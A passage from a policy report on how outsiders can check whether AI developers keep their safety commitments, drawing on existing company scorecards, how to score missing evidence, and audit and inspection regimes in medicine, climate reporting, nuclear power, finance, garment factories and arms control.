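| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence on the White House commitments, 16 companies | December 2024 | 13% to 83% |
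| Stelling and colleagues | The text of 12 safety frameworks | 2025 | 8% to 34% |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' wider safety practices | September 2025 | Google DeepMind 20%, Meta 5% |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices of 9 companies | June 2026 | F to C+ |

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded only what the frameworks say. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a framework states the maximum risk the company will accept. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100% and gave lower scores for phrases like "may consider". The median framework scored 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

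A company could therefore score three times the median by copying its rivals' best paragraphs, without running any extra tests. Broken promises also don't affect the scores. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results, but xAI's score of 16% doesn't reflect this. They acknowledge this limit and say that without independent audits, nobody can distinguish strong practice with thin documents from weak practice with detailed ones.

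Company rankings also depend on what a tracker grades. Meta (21%) scores higher than Google DeepMind (20%) on the text of its framework, because Meta describes in more detail how a disaster might happen and how it would monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also counts things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Both rankings can be right, but neither measures whether the companies kept their commitments.

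SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's 34% score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced several times.

The Future of Life Institute's index comes closer to measuring what companies actually do, and its July 2026 edition is the most recent of these assessments. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they used news reports as well as the companies' own statements. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

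Readers cannot tell from Anthropic's C+ which promises it kept. The experts could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked, and most indicators assess whether a practice is good, even if the company never promised it. Only one of the 37 specifically covers the Seoul commitments. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

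An index can mark a company down for something that a pure compliance tracker would not penalise. The experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development. A compliance tracker would have recorded those changes only as revisions.

Grades like these depend on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the experts are prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that let others download their models, because their customers can then build in the safety controls they need. The complaint is reasonable for indicators that measure safeguards run by the developer, but it doesn't explain why Mistral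 had no framework in METR's December 2025 count, since it had promised one in Seoul and can publish one however it releases its models.

### Overdue trials and vanished climate targets

Medicine has a tracker that relies on public evidence, though its task is much easier than tracking AI safety commitments. US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* explains that results are due within twelve months of the trial's primary completion date and that regulators can fine sponsors who miss the deadline. Goldacre (2015), in *How to Get All Trials Reported*, argued that a new World Health Organization statement on reporting would need audits to work. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre later built a tracker of results that are overdue under the US law.

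A clinical trial tracker can treat silence as a breach because the law requires sponsors to publish their results. If the registry has no results after the deadline, the sponsor has not complied, however good the trial was. The same test works for a promise to publish an AI safety framework by a certain date, but not for a promise to guard model weights against theft.

Even in medicine, a tracker has to know which trials a duty to report covers. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* counted 1,468 trials that had no results in the registry more than 395 days after their completion date. Only four of them were subject to the American disclosure law, according to the tracker's data from October 2020. The other 1,464 fell short of good practice but broke no law on posting results. The count of four was probably far too low, because a federal court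 had ruled that February that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017, and the tracker's data did not yet reflect the ruling. A tracker can therefore apply its own rules correctly and still give the wrong answer if the obligation has changed.

A tracker that checks only one source can also miss disclosures made elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found registry results for 500 of 1,091 trials, or 46%. A wider search that included journals and conference abstracts showed that 888 trials, or 81%, had reported results somewhere within five years. Someone who checked only the registry would therefore have wrongly concluded that at least 388 trials had not reported. Their sponsors had made results public, though they may still have broken a duty to use the registry.

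Corporate climate targets are closer to AI commitments, because companies set them voluntarily and report on them as they like. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) looked up what had happened to the targets of 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their carbon emissions by 2020. They found that 88 firms had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 had disappeared.

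*How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (Columbia News Service, 2025) uses Finnair as an example. When 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. The airline had two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

Jiang and colleagues were right to count the 320 vanished targets separately. The share of firms that failed is between about 8%, if none of those targets was missed, and 39%, if all were. Firms have good reason to announce the targets they hit, which suggests a share nearer 39%. But a firm may also drop a target because it sold the business the target covered, or because a new manager preferred another measure.

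Few people noticed either the failures or the disappearances. The media covered only three of the 88 firms that failed, and Jiang and colleagues found no significant market reaction. Announcing a target had earlier brought firms better press and better ratings for social and environmental responsibility, yet they faced almost no consequences for missing it. This is a good argument for having someone track such commitments.

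### How to score silence

A tracker that relies on public evidence will often find nothing to show whether a company kept an AI safety commitment. The company may have broken it, or may have kept it without saying so. The tracker can score missing evidence as a failure or as unknown, and that choice can reverse a ranking of companies.

Two imaginary developers have made the same ten promises. Developer A publishes a lot, including its own shortcomings, while Developer B publishes little.

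| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promises with evidence that it kept them | 6 | 4 |
| Promises with evidence that it broke them | 3 | 0 |
| Promises with no evidence | 1 | 6 |
| Score if silence counts as failure | 6 of 10 = 60% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| Score if the tracker leaves unknowns out | 6 of 9 = 67% | 4 of 4 = 100% |
| Lowest and highest possible true score | 60% to 70% | 40% to 100% |

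If a tracker counts silence as failure, A scores higher than B, even though A is the only one known to have broken a promise. This rule has the advantage that B can raise its score by publishing more, but readers will take B's 40% to mean that it broke six promises, when there is no evidence that it broke any.

Leaving the unknowns out of the score is worse, because it rewards companies for hiding their failures. B gets a perfect score even though only four of its ten promises can be confirmed, and A could get one too by deleting its three admissions from its website.

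The ranges in the last row are all that the evidence supports. They overlap, so the tracker can't determine which developer keeps its promises better. Ranges still give a company some reason to hide things, because A would raise its upper limit from 70% to 100% by deleting its admissions. The tracker should therefore publish the number of unknowns beside each range and keep copies of A's admissions.

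Wang and colleagues scored a lack of public evidence as zero. They acknowledge that a company may have kept a commitment without publishing any evidence, and that only one of the eight commitments promised public reporting. They still considered the rule fair, because the companies had made the commitments publicly and say they support transparency. Their study is therefore a good measure of how much companies disclose, but a less reliable guide to how many promises they broke.

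Public evidence is least reliable for checking promises that involve secrets. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The study gives the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual company scores it reports average about 17%. Some of the companies' silence on this is good security practice. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had announced agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. A company that briefed officials in confidence would have scored zero, the same as one that shared nothing.

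Some companies may have scored zero because a commitment barely applied to them, rather than because they were silent. Wang and colleagues point out that certain signatories largely don't develop models, and such companies have few weights of their own to protect. But companies with no products that generate images or sound received full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound. A third answer, "does not apply", would have fixed both problems.

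How much a tracker can infer from a developer's silence depends on how likely developers are to publish evidence when they keep a promise. Suppose that 50 of 100 developers keep a promise to run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and that the 50 who break it publish nothing. Nearly all who keep it will announce the bounty, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. If 45 do, that leaves 5 silent developers who kept the promise and 50 who broke it, so a silent developer has a 5 in 55 chance, or 9%, of having kept it.

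Suppose instead that the promise is to guard against theft by insiders, and that only 10 of the 50 developers who keep it publish anything. That leaves 90 silent developers, of whom 40 kept the promise and 50 broke it. A silent developer therefore has a 44% chance of having kept its promise, barely below the 50% that the tracker would have assumed before looking.

The figures are invented, but they support a workable rule. A tracker should score silence as a breach if the promise was to publish something, or if nobody could carry it out in secret. Under this rule, the eight companies that scored zero in Wang's study on encouraging outsiders to report flaws probably deserved it. For other promises, the tracker should record silence as "could not be determined". The eleven zeros on model weights belong in that group, except any given to companies to which the promise didn't apply.

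Asking companies directly helps, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and those five took the top five places. Perhaps companies that take safety seriously are also more willing to answer questions about it. Answering also raises a company's score directly, because it earns credit on one of the 37 indicators and fills gaps that would otherwise count against the company. The effect can't be enormous, since Z.ai answered and finished just 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

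xAI had answered in earlier editions. In 2026 it didn't, and its grade fell from D to F. The institute's report now states that there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and it criticises specific gaps in xAI's published tests as well. The gaps are visible to anyone, but an outsider can't tell whether the missing team is a fact about xAI's staff or about what xAI publishes. The institute acknowledges the general difficulty of separating poor transparency from poor practice.

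Even if companies answered every question, the institute couldn't confirm that they kept their promises about confidential work, because it can't independently verify their answers and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It doesn't try to grade how much they invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. A tracker can verify that kind of promise only if someone is allowed to see the security records.

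## Industry monitors that see the plans and publish only a verdict

Other industries have let outsiders examine their private records for decades, on the understanding that most of what the outsiders find stays private. These arrangements differ in four flows of information:

1. what the monitor sees
2. what the organisation receives from the monitor
3. what a regulator or insurer receives
4. what the public receives

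The food inspector who sees a restaurant's recipes might also give the owner a list of twelve faults and send the insurer a score. Customers learn very little from the sign in the window, but the kitchen may still get safer because the owner has the list and knows that the insurer has the score. If the inspector is lenient, customers could instead see a reassuring sign while the kitchen stays as bad as before.

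| Arrangement | Monitor sees | Organisation gets | Regulator, insurer or buyer gets | Public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-security audits (SOC 2 and SOC 3) | Safeguards and records | Full SOC 2 report | SOC 2 report, if the company shares it | SOC 3 opinion, without the tests |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Plants, staff and simulated emergencies | Report and a rating from 1 to 5 | Insurer gets the reports, regulator some data | Figures for the whole industry |
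| Facebook's privacy assessments | Staff, documents and the safeguards Facebook listed | Full assessment | Full assessment | Redacted copy |
| HSBC's money-laundering monitor | The bank's records and staff | Full report | Full report | Short summaries in court letters |
| Bangladesh Accord | Buildings, wiring and fire exits | Report and repair plan | Report and repair plan | Report and repair plan |

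### SOC 2 and SOC 3 reports

A company that stores other people's data, such as a cloud provider, may have thousands of customers who want to know whether their data is safe. It can't let them all inspect its computers, so it hires an accounting firm to examine its controls on their behalf. These are safeguards and routine checks, such as cancelling the password of anyone who leaves the company. American accountants developed a family of reports for this purpose, called System and Organization Controls (SOC).

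The accountants' main product is the SOC 2 report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, it contains management's statement about its system and controls, the accountant's opinion, and a description of the tests and their results. Only customers, management and other specified parties may use it, as Withum's *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance* explains. Anyone may use a SOC 3 report. It states whether the controls were effective but, according to Linford & Co's *SOC 3 Reports*, leaves out the processes, the controls and the tests.

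Suppose an accountant checks 25 people who left a company and finds that two of them could still log in a month later. The accountant may reasonably conclude that the controls worked well enough overall. A hospital that reads the SOC 2 report can see the two cases and decide that's too many for patient records. Someone who reads the SOC 3 report learns only that the controls were effective.

The short public report still rests on the same tests as the long one. The accounting firm Moss Adams points out that a company generally has to complete a SOC 2 examination before it can ask for a SOC 3 report. Customers who hold the long version would also notice if the short one misrepresented it, so the public can rely on them to some extent, because their own data is at stake.

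That protection would be weaker for severe risks from AI. A developer's business customers would read a confidential report with their own data in mind, and few would have a reason to check whether the developer's models could help someone make a pathogen. Most of the people a pathogen would harm are not customers.

A SOC report also assesses compliance more than adequacy. The accountant uses the profession's criteria to judge whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. The customer still has to decide whether those commitments are enough. The Journal of Accountancy warns that a customer who obtains a report is still responsible for the risk.

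### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO describes its methods in a chapter it wrote for *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026.

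A team visits each plant about every two years. The fullest reviews involve 18 to 25 experts, including engineers and operators on loan from other plants. They observe work across the plant, from maintenance to radiation protection, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with INPO's standards, which often exceed legal requirements.

The team then meets the company's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a rating from 1 to 5. The executive also hears comments that INPO calls "often intuitive" about problems that have not yet affected the plant's performance. An inspector who had to publish everything would probably leave those out, because hunches are hard to defend in public. INPO argues that plant staff also need a promise of confidentiality to speak frankly. Members may not pass its reports to outsiders and are supposed to keep them out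 of lawsuits.

The ratings are secret, but they affect what members pay for insurance, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. INPO can ultimately suspend the company's membership.

INPO works alongside the regulator, the NRC, which receives some of INPO's performance data and may observe certain evaluations if the company agrees. When INPO discovers that a plant has broken a federal rule, it tells the company, which is supposed to report itself. If the company doesn't, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

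INPO's figures on its effect are encouraging. At the end of 2024, the median plant's capability factor, roughly the share of its maximum output it can supply, was above 93%. Accident rates and workers' radiation doses were near record lows, and far fewer plants were in the lower rating categories than in the past.

These figures show that plants improved while INPO was monitoring them, but not how much INPO contributed. All American operators are members, so there is no group of similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had a commercial reason to keep their plants running. The best test would be whether plants with poor ratings later had more accidents, but outsiders can't check that while the ratings are secret.

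INPO is also fairly open about setbacks. The industry wants to halve the number of serious events compared with 2021, and INPO says this is "proving to be challenging". Emergency reactor shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. In 2003 INPO began special visits to check reactor cooling systems because leaks at several plants had corroded parts that contain the pressure. By then it had been evaluating plants for more than twenty years, so its ordinary reviews could apparently miss a serious fault.

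People who live near a plant can't find out its rating, so they have to trust that the chief executive, the insurer and the other operators will act on it. That trust is more reasonable in nuclear power than in most industries, because the operators know that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. For most of INPO's history, they also had little reason to take customers from each other. AI developers share the fear of a public backlash, but they compete directly, and a developer whose rival got a poor rating might be tempted to leak it.

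### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011, Facebook settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, which had accused it of misleading users about who could see their information. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to maintain a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to examine it every two years.

The order largely determined the wording of the verdict. It required each assessment to certify that the controls were operating "with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" of privacy, as quoted in the Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). PwC (2013) gave its opinion in almost exactly those words, and PwC (2017) repeated it.

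The 2017 assessment covered the two years to February 11, 2017. EPIC (2018), a privacy organisation, points out that PwC prepared it after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users.

PwC could have been right about everything it tested and still have missed the problem, because it measured Facebook against a privacy programme that Facebook itself had described. In 2015 that programme consisted of nine general statements and 61 controls. PwC questioned staff, observed procedures and inspected documents, but it stated that it had not examined whether Facebook complied with privacy law.

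The controls on outside app developers mattered most. According to the government's complaint, developers generally only had to tick a box accepting Facebook's rules to get access to users' data, and Facebook enforced those rules inadequately, influenced by how much money an offending developer brought in. The complaint alleges that Facebook never told the assessor about this. If so, the assessments failed on completeness because Facebook had not declared everything relevant, and testing the 61 controls more carefully would not have made up for that.

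The FTC received the full reports and spotted one gap. In June 2015 it asked whether PwC had checked how Facebook's acquisitions affected the company's privacy programme. PwC replied in a letter, released with Facebook's own (Facebook, 2015), that it had left out affiliates that Facebook ran independently but had tested any Facebook controls they used. Facebook had finished buying WhatsApp, a messaging service with hundreds of millions of users, in October 2014. The readable parts of the letters don't show how PwC treated WhatsApp.

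Two years later the FTC asked about acquisitions again. Facebook answered that it had added a control for them in 2015 and that PwC had tested it. The public learned of this correspondence only in 2018, when EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit.

Ordinary users got even less information. The FTC posted the 2017 assessment on its website, but the Los Angeles Times reported in *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018) that more than half of the assessment's 54 pages were fully blacked out. Readers could see that the controls had passed but not what most of them were. It was also unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

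The verdict changed in a later PwC report, described in The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, which found that Facebook had no appropriate procedure for handling misuse of data by outsiders. PwC couldn't complete that examination, but wrote that if it had, it would have concluded that the controls were not effective enough.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new FTC order. The assessor now has to do its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, according to the FTC. It may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert, and the FTC must approve the assessor, as the law firm Hunton explains. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify compliance and faces civil and criminal penalties if the certification is false.

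The first assessment under these rules, by the consultancy Protiviti (2021), found that "substantial" shortfalls remained, though it also recognised Facebook's efforts to rebuild its programme. Stricter standards, as well as better access, may partly explain the stricter verdict. The public still couldn't learn what the shortfalls were, because the version MLex described in *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* had the full explanation blacked out.

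Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor who has read an AI developer's unredacted document could publicly state whether the redactions are reasonable. Readers still wouldn't know what was redacted, but they would no longer have only the company's word that the redactions were necessary.

### The court dispute over HSBC

HSBC admitted in December 2012 that it had failed to stop money laundering, including by Mexican drug traffickers, and agreed to pay about $1.9 billion. American prosecutors filed criminal charges but promised to drop them after five years if the bank reformed. A monitor, the former prosecutor Michael Cherkasky, examined the bank's progress and reported to the bank and the authorities.

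The public received only short summaries in the prosecutors' letters to the court. In April 2015 the prosecutors wrote that the monitor had found progress but it was too slow. An outsider couldn't tell from this which parts of the bank were behind, or whether the delay left criminals an easy way to move money.

Hubert Dean Moore Jr., a customer in a dispute with HSBC over his mortgage, asked the court to release the monitor's full report. In January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ordered that a redacted version be published. The bank and the prosecutors appealed, arguing that criminals could use the report to find weaknesses in the bank's defences, and that employees would be less candid with monitors if they expected their words to become public.

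The appeals court reversed the order in July 2017, in *United States v. HSBC Bank USA*, holding that the judge had no general power to supervise the agreement between the prosecutors and the bank. He therefore didn't need the report to do his job, and the public had no right to see it as a court record. The court didn't settle whether publication would have been dangerous. The agreement expired that December and the prosecutors dropped the charges. They had read far more than the public and may well have been right to do so, but outsiders couldn't compare their decision with the monitor's findings.

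The original agreement could have prevented much of this fight by stating which parts of each report would become public. The bank's employees would then have known what to expect when they spoke to the monitor. The Illinois AI law specifies, in general terms, which parts of its audit reports become public.

### Factories that published their repair plans

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

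The Accord's engineers inspected each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The Accord then published the inspection report and a repair plan under the factory's name, with a deadline and current status for each item, so anyone could track each repair. For example, a plan might list a fire door needed on a particular staircase, the deadline for installing it and whether the owner had done so.

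By October 2014 the engineers had found more than 80,000 hazards in about 1,100 factories. The first Accord ended in spring 2018, and by then the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from the initial inspections. Many of the repairs were late, and the public could see this. In 2015 labour groups used the published plans to show that many of H&M's main suppliers were behind schedule on repairs, in some cases to fire exits.

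Publication let thousands of workers compare their factory's plan with the building between inspections. Someone who sews on the third floor can tell whether the new fire door exists. Several brands often bought from the same factory, and each could see whether the factory had made its repairs. But publication alone probably didn't achieve the 85%. The Accord was also legally binding, and brands had to stop buying from factories that refused to make repairs.

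The same openness would be dangerous for many security measures at an AI developer. Publishing that a factory lacks a fire door warns the people inside and helps almost nobody do harm, but publishing a specific flaw in a developer's security would alert thieves before the developer had fixed it.

Part of the Accord's method could still work. A monitor could report that it found 40 weaknesses in March, that the developer had fixed 31 by June, and that the oldest serious one had been open for 90 days. Outsiders could then see whether the developer was making progress, while an attacker would learn little. The monitor could publish the details once the repairs were done. Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from penetration testing, in which experts attack a client's systems with permission. They think clients need privacy while they fix the problems, but that the findings should eventually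 become public so others can learn.

Many promises in safety frameworks don't involve secrets of this kind. A monitor could safely publish, item by item, whether a developer had opened a channel for staff to report breaches or completed the training it had promised. The developer's employees could then notice if the published status was wrong, as the garment workers did.

### When a bare verdict is credible

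A verdict means more if readers can look up the criteria behind it. The criteria for SOC reports are public, so a customer who reads that a company's security controls were effective can find out roughly what the accountant had to consider. Facebook's users couldn't do this, because the criteria were mostly Facebook's own list of controls, and much of that list was hidden in the public copy. An AI developer's published framework gives a monitor a public standard to start from, but where the wording is vague, the monitor should publish its interpretation with the verdict.

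It also helps if a regulator sees more than the public does and can act on what it sees. INPO has the NRC behind it, and HSBC's monitor had prosecutors who could revive the criminal case. The FTC had the complete Facebook assessments but brought its case only after Cambridge Analytica became a public scandal. A regulator needs both the legal power and the expertise to challenge what it receives. Brundage and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts.

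A monitor should publish the limits of its check next to its verdict. PwC disclosed that it had excluded independently run affiliates only in a confidential letter, which readers of the published opinion could not see. A monitor of an AI developer might write: "The developer followed its testing schedule for models released between January and June. We did not examine models used only inside the company." It should also state whether it looked for deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues note that financial audits have a weak record of detecting fraud, although much of the public assumes that they rule it out.

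A bad verdict has to cost the organisation something. INPO's members pay more for insurance, and Bangladeshi factories could lose their customers. These penalties have a drawback, because the more a bad verdict costs, the more an organisation gains by misleading the monitor. Facebook's 2019 order deals with this by making a false certificate punishable in itself. (The monitor's own incentives matter too, especially if the organisation pays its fee.)

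The Illinois audits will meet several of these conditions, but the attorney general will see only the redacted copy and so will initially know little more than the public. No regulator backs the auditors under the White House Accord, and they have no duty to publish a verdict.

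## International inspectors, state secrets and undeclared activity

Facebook's assessor tested the safeguards that Facebook had listed, but according to the government, the actual problem was something the company had not listed. Inspectors who check compliance with nuclear and chemical weapons treaties have faced this difficulty for decades. They distinguish a correct declaration, in which everything is true, from a complete one, which leaves out nothing relevant.

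Suppose the restaurant owner hands the food inspector a list of every jar in his kitchen, and she opens them all and finds what the labels say. The list is correct, but it is incomplete if the owner also keeps a sack of peanuts in a cellar he didn't mention, and she won't find the sack by checking the jars more carefully.

Syria appears to have hidden a nuclear reactor in much the same way. In 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checked a small reactor near Damascus and concluded that Syria's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) also repeats its long-standing assessment that a building at Dair Alzour, which Israel bombed in 2007, was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

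Inspectors could settle the question only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell. They visited several sites in August 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA then established that the former authorities had failed to report a reactor under construction, a plant for making fuel and a fuel storage site. Its board closed the case soon afterwards, nineteen years after the bombing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities*.

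### From a declaration to a published conclusion

Most countries have promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check. It does so in five steps:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities, and reports later changes.
2. The IAEA keeps accounts of the material, much as a shop keeps track of its stock.
3. Inspectors count and weigh the material and take samples. They also install seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved something between visits.
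4. Analysts compare the results with everything else the IAEA knows, including satellite images and information from other governments. They have to follow up every inconsistency.
5. The IAEA publishes a conclusion about the state once a year.

The accounts use simple arithmetic. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find 547 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb.

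A gap of 3 kg may be just measurement error. But a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The accounts of a plant that size can't rule out a theft, so the IAEA also relies on its seals and cameras.

Surveillance equipment works only while nobody interrupts it. In June 2022 Iran removed equipment that the IAEA had installed under a 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA says it therefore lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In 2023 Iran let the IAEA put cameras in workshops that made centrifuge parts, but withheld the recordings. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the centrifuges they see, but they can't tell how many more Iran made and moved elsewhere.

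### Why one word matters in the conclusions

The IAEA describes each state using one of a few fixed phrases, depending on what it was able to check, rather than simply passing or failing it. An article on the Egyptian news site El Balad, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, gives most of the figures from the latest Safeguards Statement, which covers 2025. The IAEA made nearly 3,000 field checks that year at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations.

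| What the IAEA concluded for 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and the search for undeclared activity continues | 63 |
| Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, but the state has not accepted the Additional Protocol | 32 |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed (the five recognised nuclear-weapon states) | 5 |
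| The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 |
| No conclusion about declared material at several facilities (Iran) | 1 |
| No conclusion, because an outdated agreement limits the checks | 11 |

Concluding that "all" nuclear material is in peaceful use, rather than only "declared" material, requires checking that a state's declarations are complete as well as correct. The IAEA reached this stronger conclusion for only 75 of the 190 states (about 39%), the same number as in 2024, even though it has legal rights, its own laboratories and decades of practice. AI trackers should therefore expect to reach a conclusion about completeness only rarely.

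The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors broader powers, came out of a failure in Iraq. In the 1980s, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared material and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the site where they had been checking the declared material.

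The IAEA's board approved a model for the protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and certain research that uses no nuclear material. It has to describe every building on a nuclear site, which would have made Iraq's secret work harder to hide. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material.

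The protocol is voluntary, and states disagree about whether it should be. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) calls it indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material. According to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, most countries in the Non-Aligned Movement want it to remain voluntary. The EU is right that the protocol is needed for this assurance, since the IAEA says it cannot give it otherwise. But a state may reasonably object to extra inspections that its original treaty didn't require.

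The IAEA has also stopped drawing any conclusion about some states with little or no nuclear activity, because their old agreements limit its checks so severely. These agreements suspend both the state's duty to send a first inventory and the IAEA's right to verify anything on the ground. At the end of 2023, 21 states had such an agreement, including Saudi Arabia, and the IAEA was still concluding that their declared material was in peaceful use.

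By the end of 2025 their number had fallen to 11. The refusal to give them a conclusion may have pushed some states to update their agreements.

A state can miss the IAEA's stronger conclusion through no fault of its own. The European Union notes that Ukraine missed it again because conditions outside its control kept inspectors from verifying some of its declared material. The IAEA found nothing in Ukraine that pointed to weapons work.

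Iran, a more serious case, has allowed almost no inspections since the United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not conclude that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for breaching its obligations, the first such report in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Because the inspectors had a legal right of access, Iran's refusal was a breach, even though that right did not get them in.

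### What the IAEA keeps secret

States accept inspections partly because the IAEA promises to protect what it learns. Its staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information. Under the standard agreement, it can publish even summary figures about a state's nuclear material only if its board decides to and the state agrees. A state can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did with several experienced ones in 2023. The IAEA says this seriously affected its work at enrichment plants.

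Governments receive the full annual report, while the public gets the Safeguards Statement with some background. Publishing even that much requires a decision, so the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna (2026), in *Agenda item 5(c)*, asked for the 2025 Statement to be made public. Readers can look up which conclusion each state received, but they can't examine the measurements behind it.

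A document is also hard to keep secret once many governments have it. The Associated Press learned of the Syrian findings from a confidential report the IAEA had sent to its members. An AI developer would probably worry about similar leaks if a monitor shared its reports widely.

### Chemical weapons and the deadlines that slipped

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has checked commitments closer to a dated safety goal. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on April 29, 1997, states had to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them on a schedule. For the most dangerous category, they had to destroy 1% within three years, 20% within five, 45% within seven and everything within ten. The treaty allowed extensions, but none beyond April 29, 2012.

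The early milestones meant that a state couldn't do nothing for nine years and then announce a problem. States also had to file plans and reports on each year's work. The UK government still has to deal with old weapons that people dig up. According to its 2025 report on the convention, its destruction plan is due at least 60 days before the end of the year, and its report on the work is due within 60 days after.

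Even so, the deadlines slipped badly. Albania was the first country to finish, in July 2007, more than two months late. Russia and the United States, which had by far the largest stockpiles, both received extensions to 2012 and missed that date too. The members could not grant another extension, so in December 2011 they voted to let the late countries continue under closer reporting, with completion dates that those countries proposed themselves.

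Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. The United States finished on July 7, 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, partly because local opposition to burning the weapons led the government to build plants that used other methods. By then, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes its members had declared.

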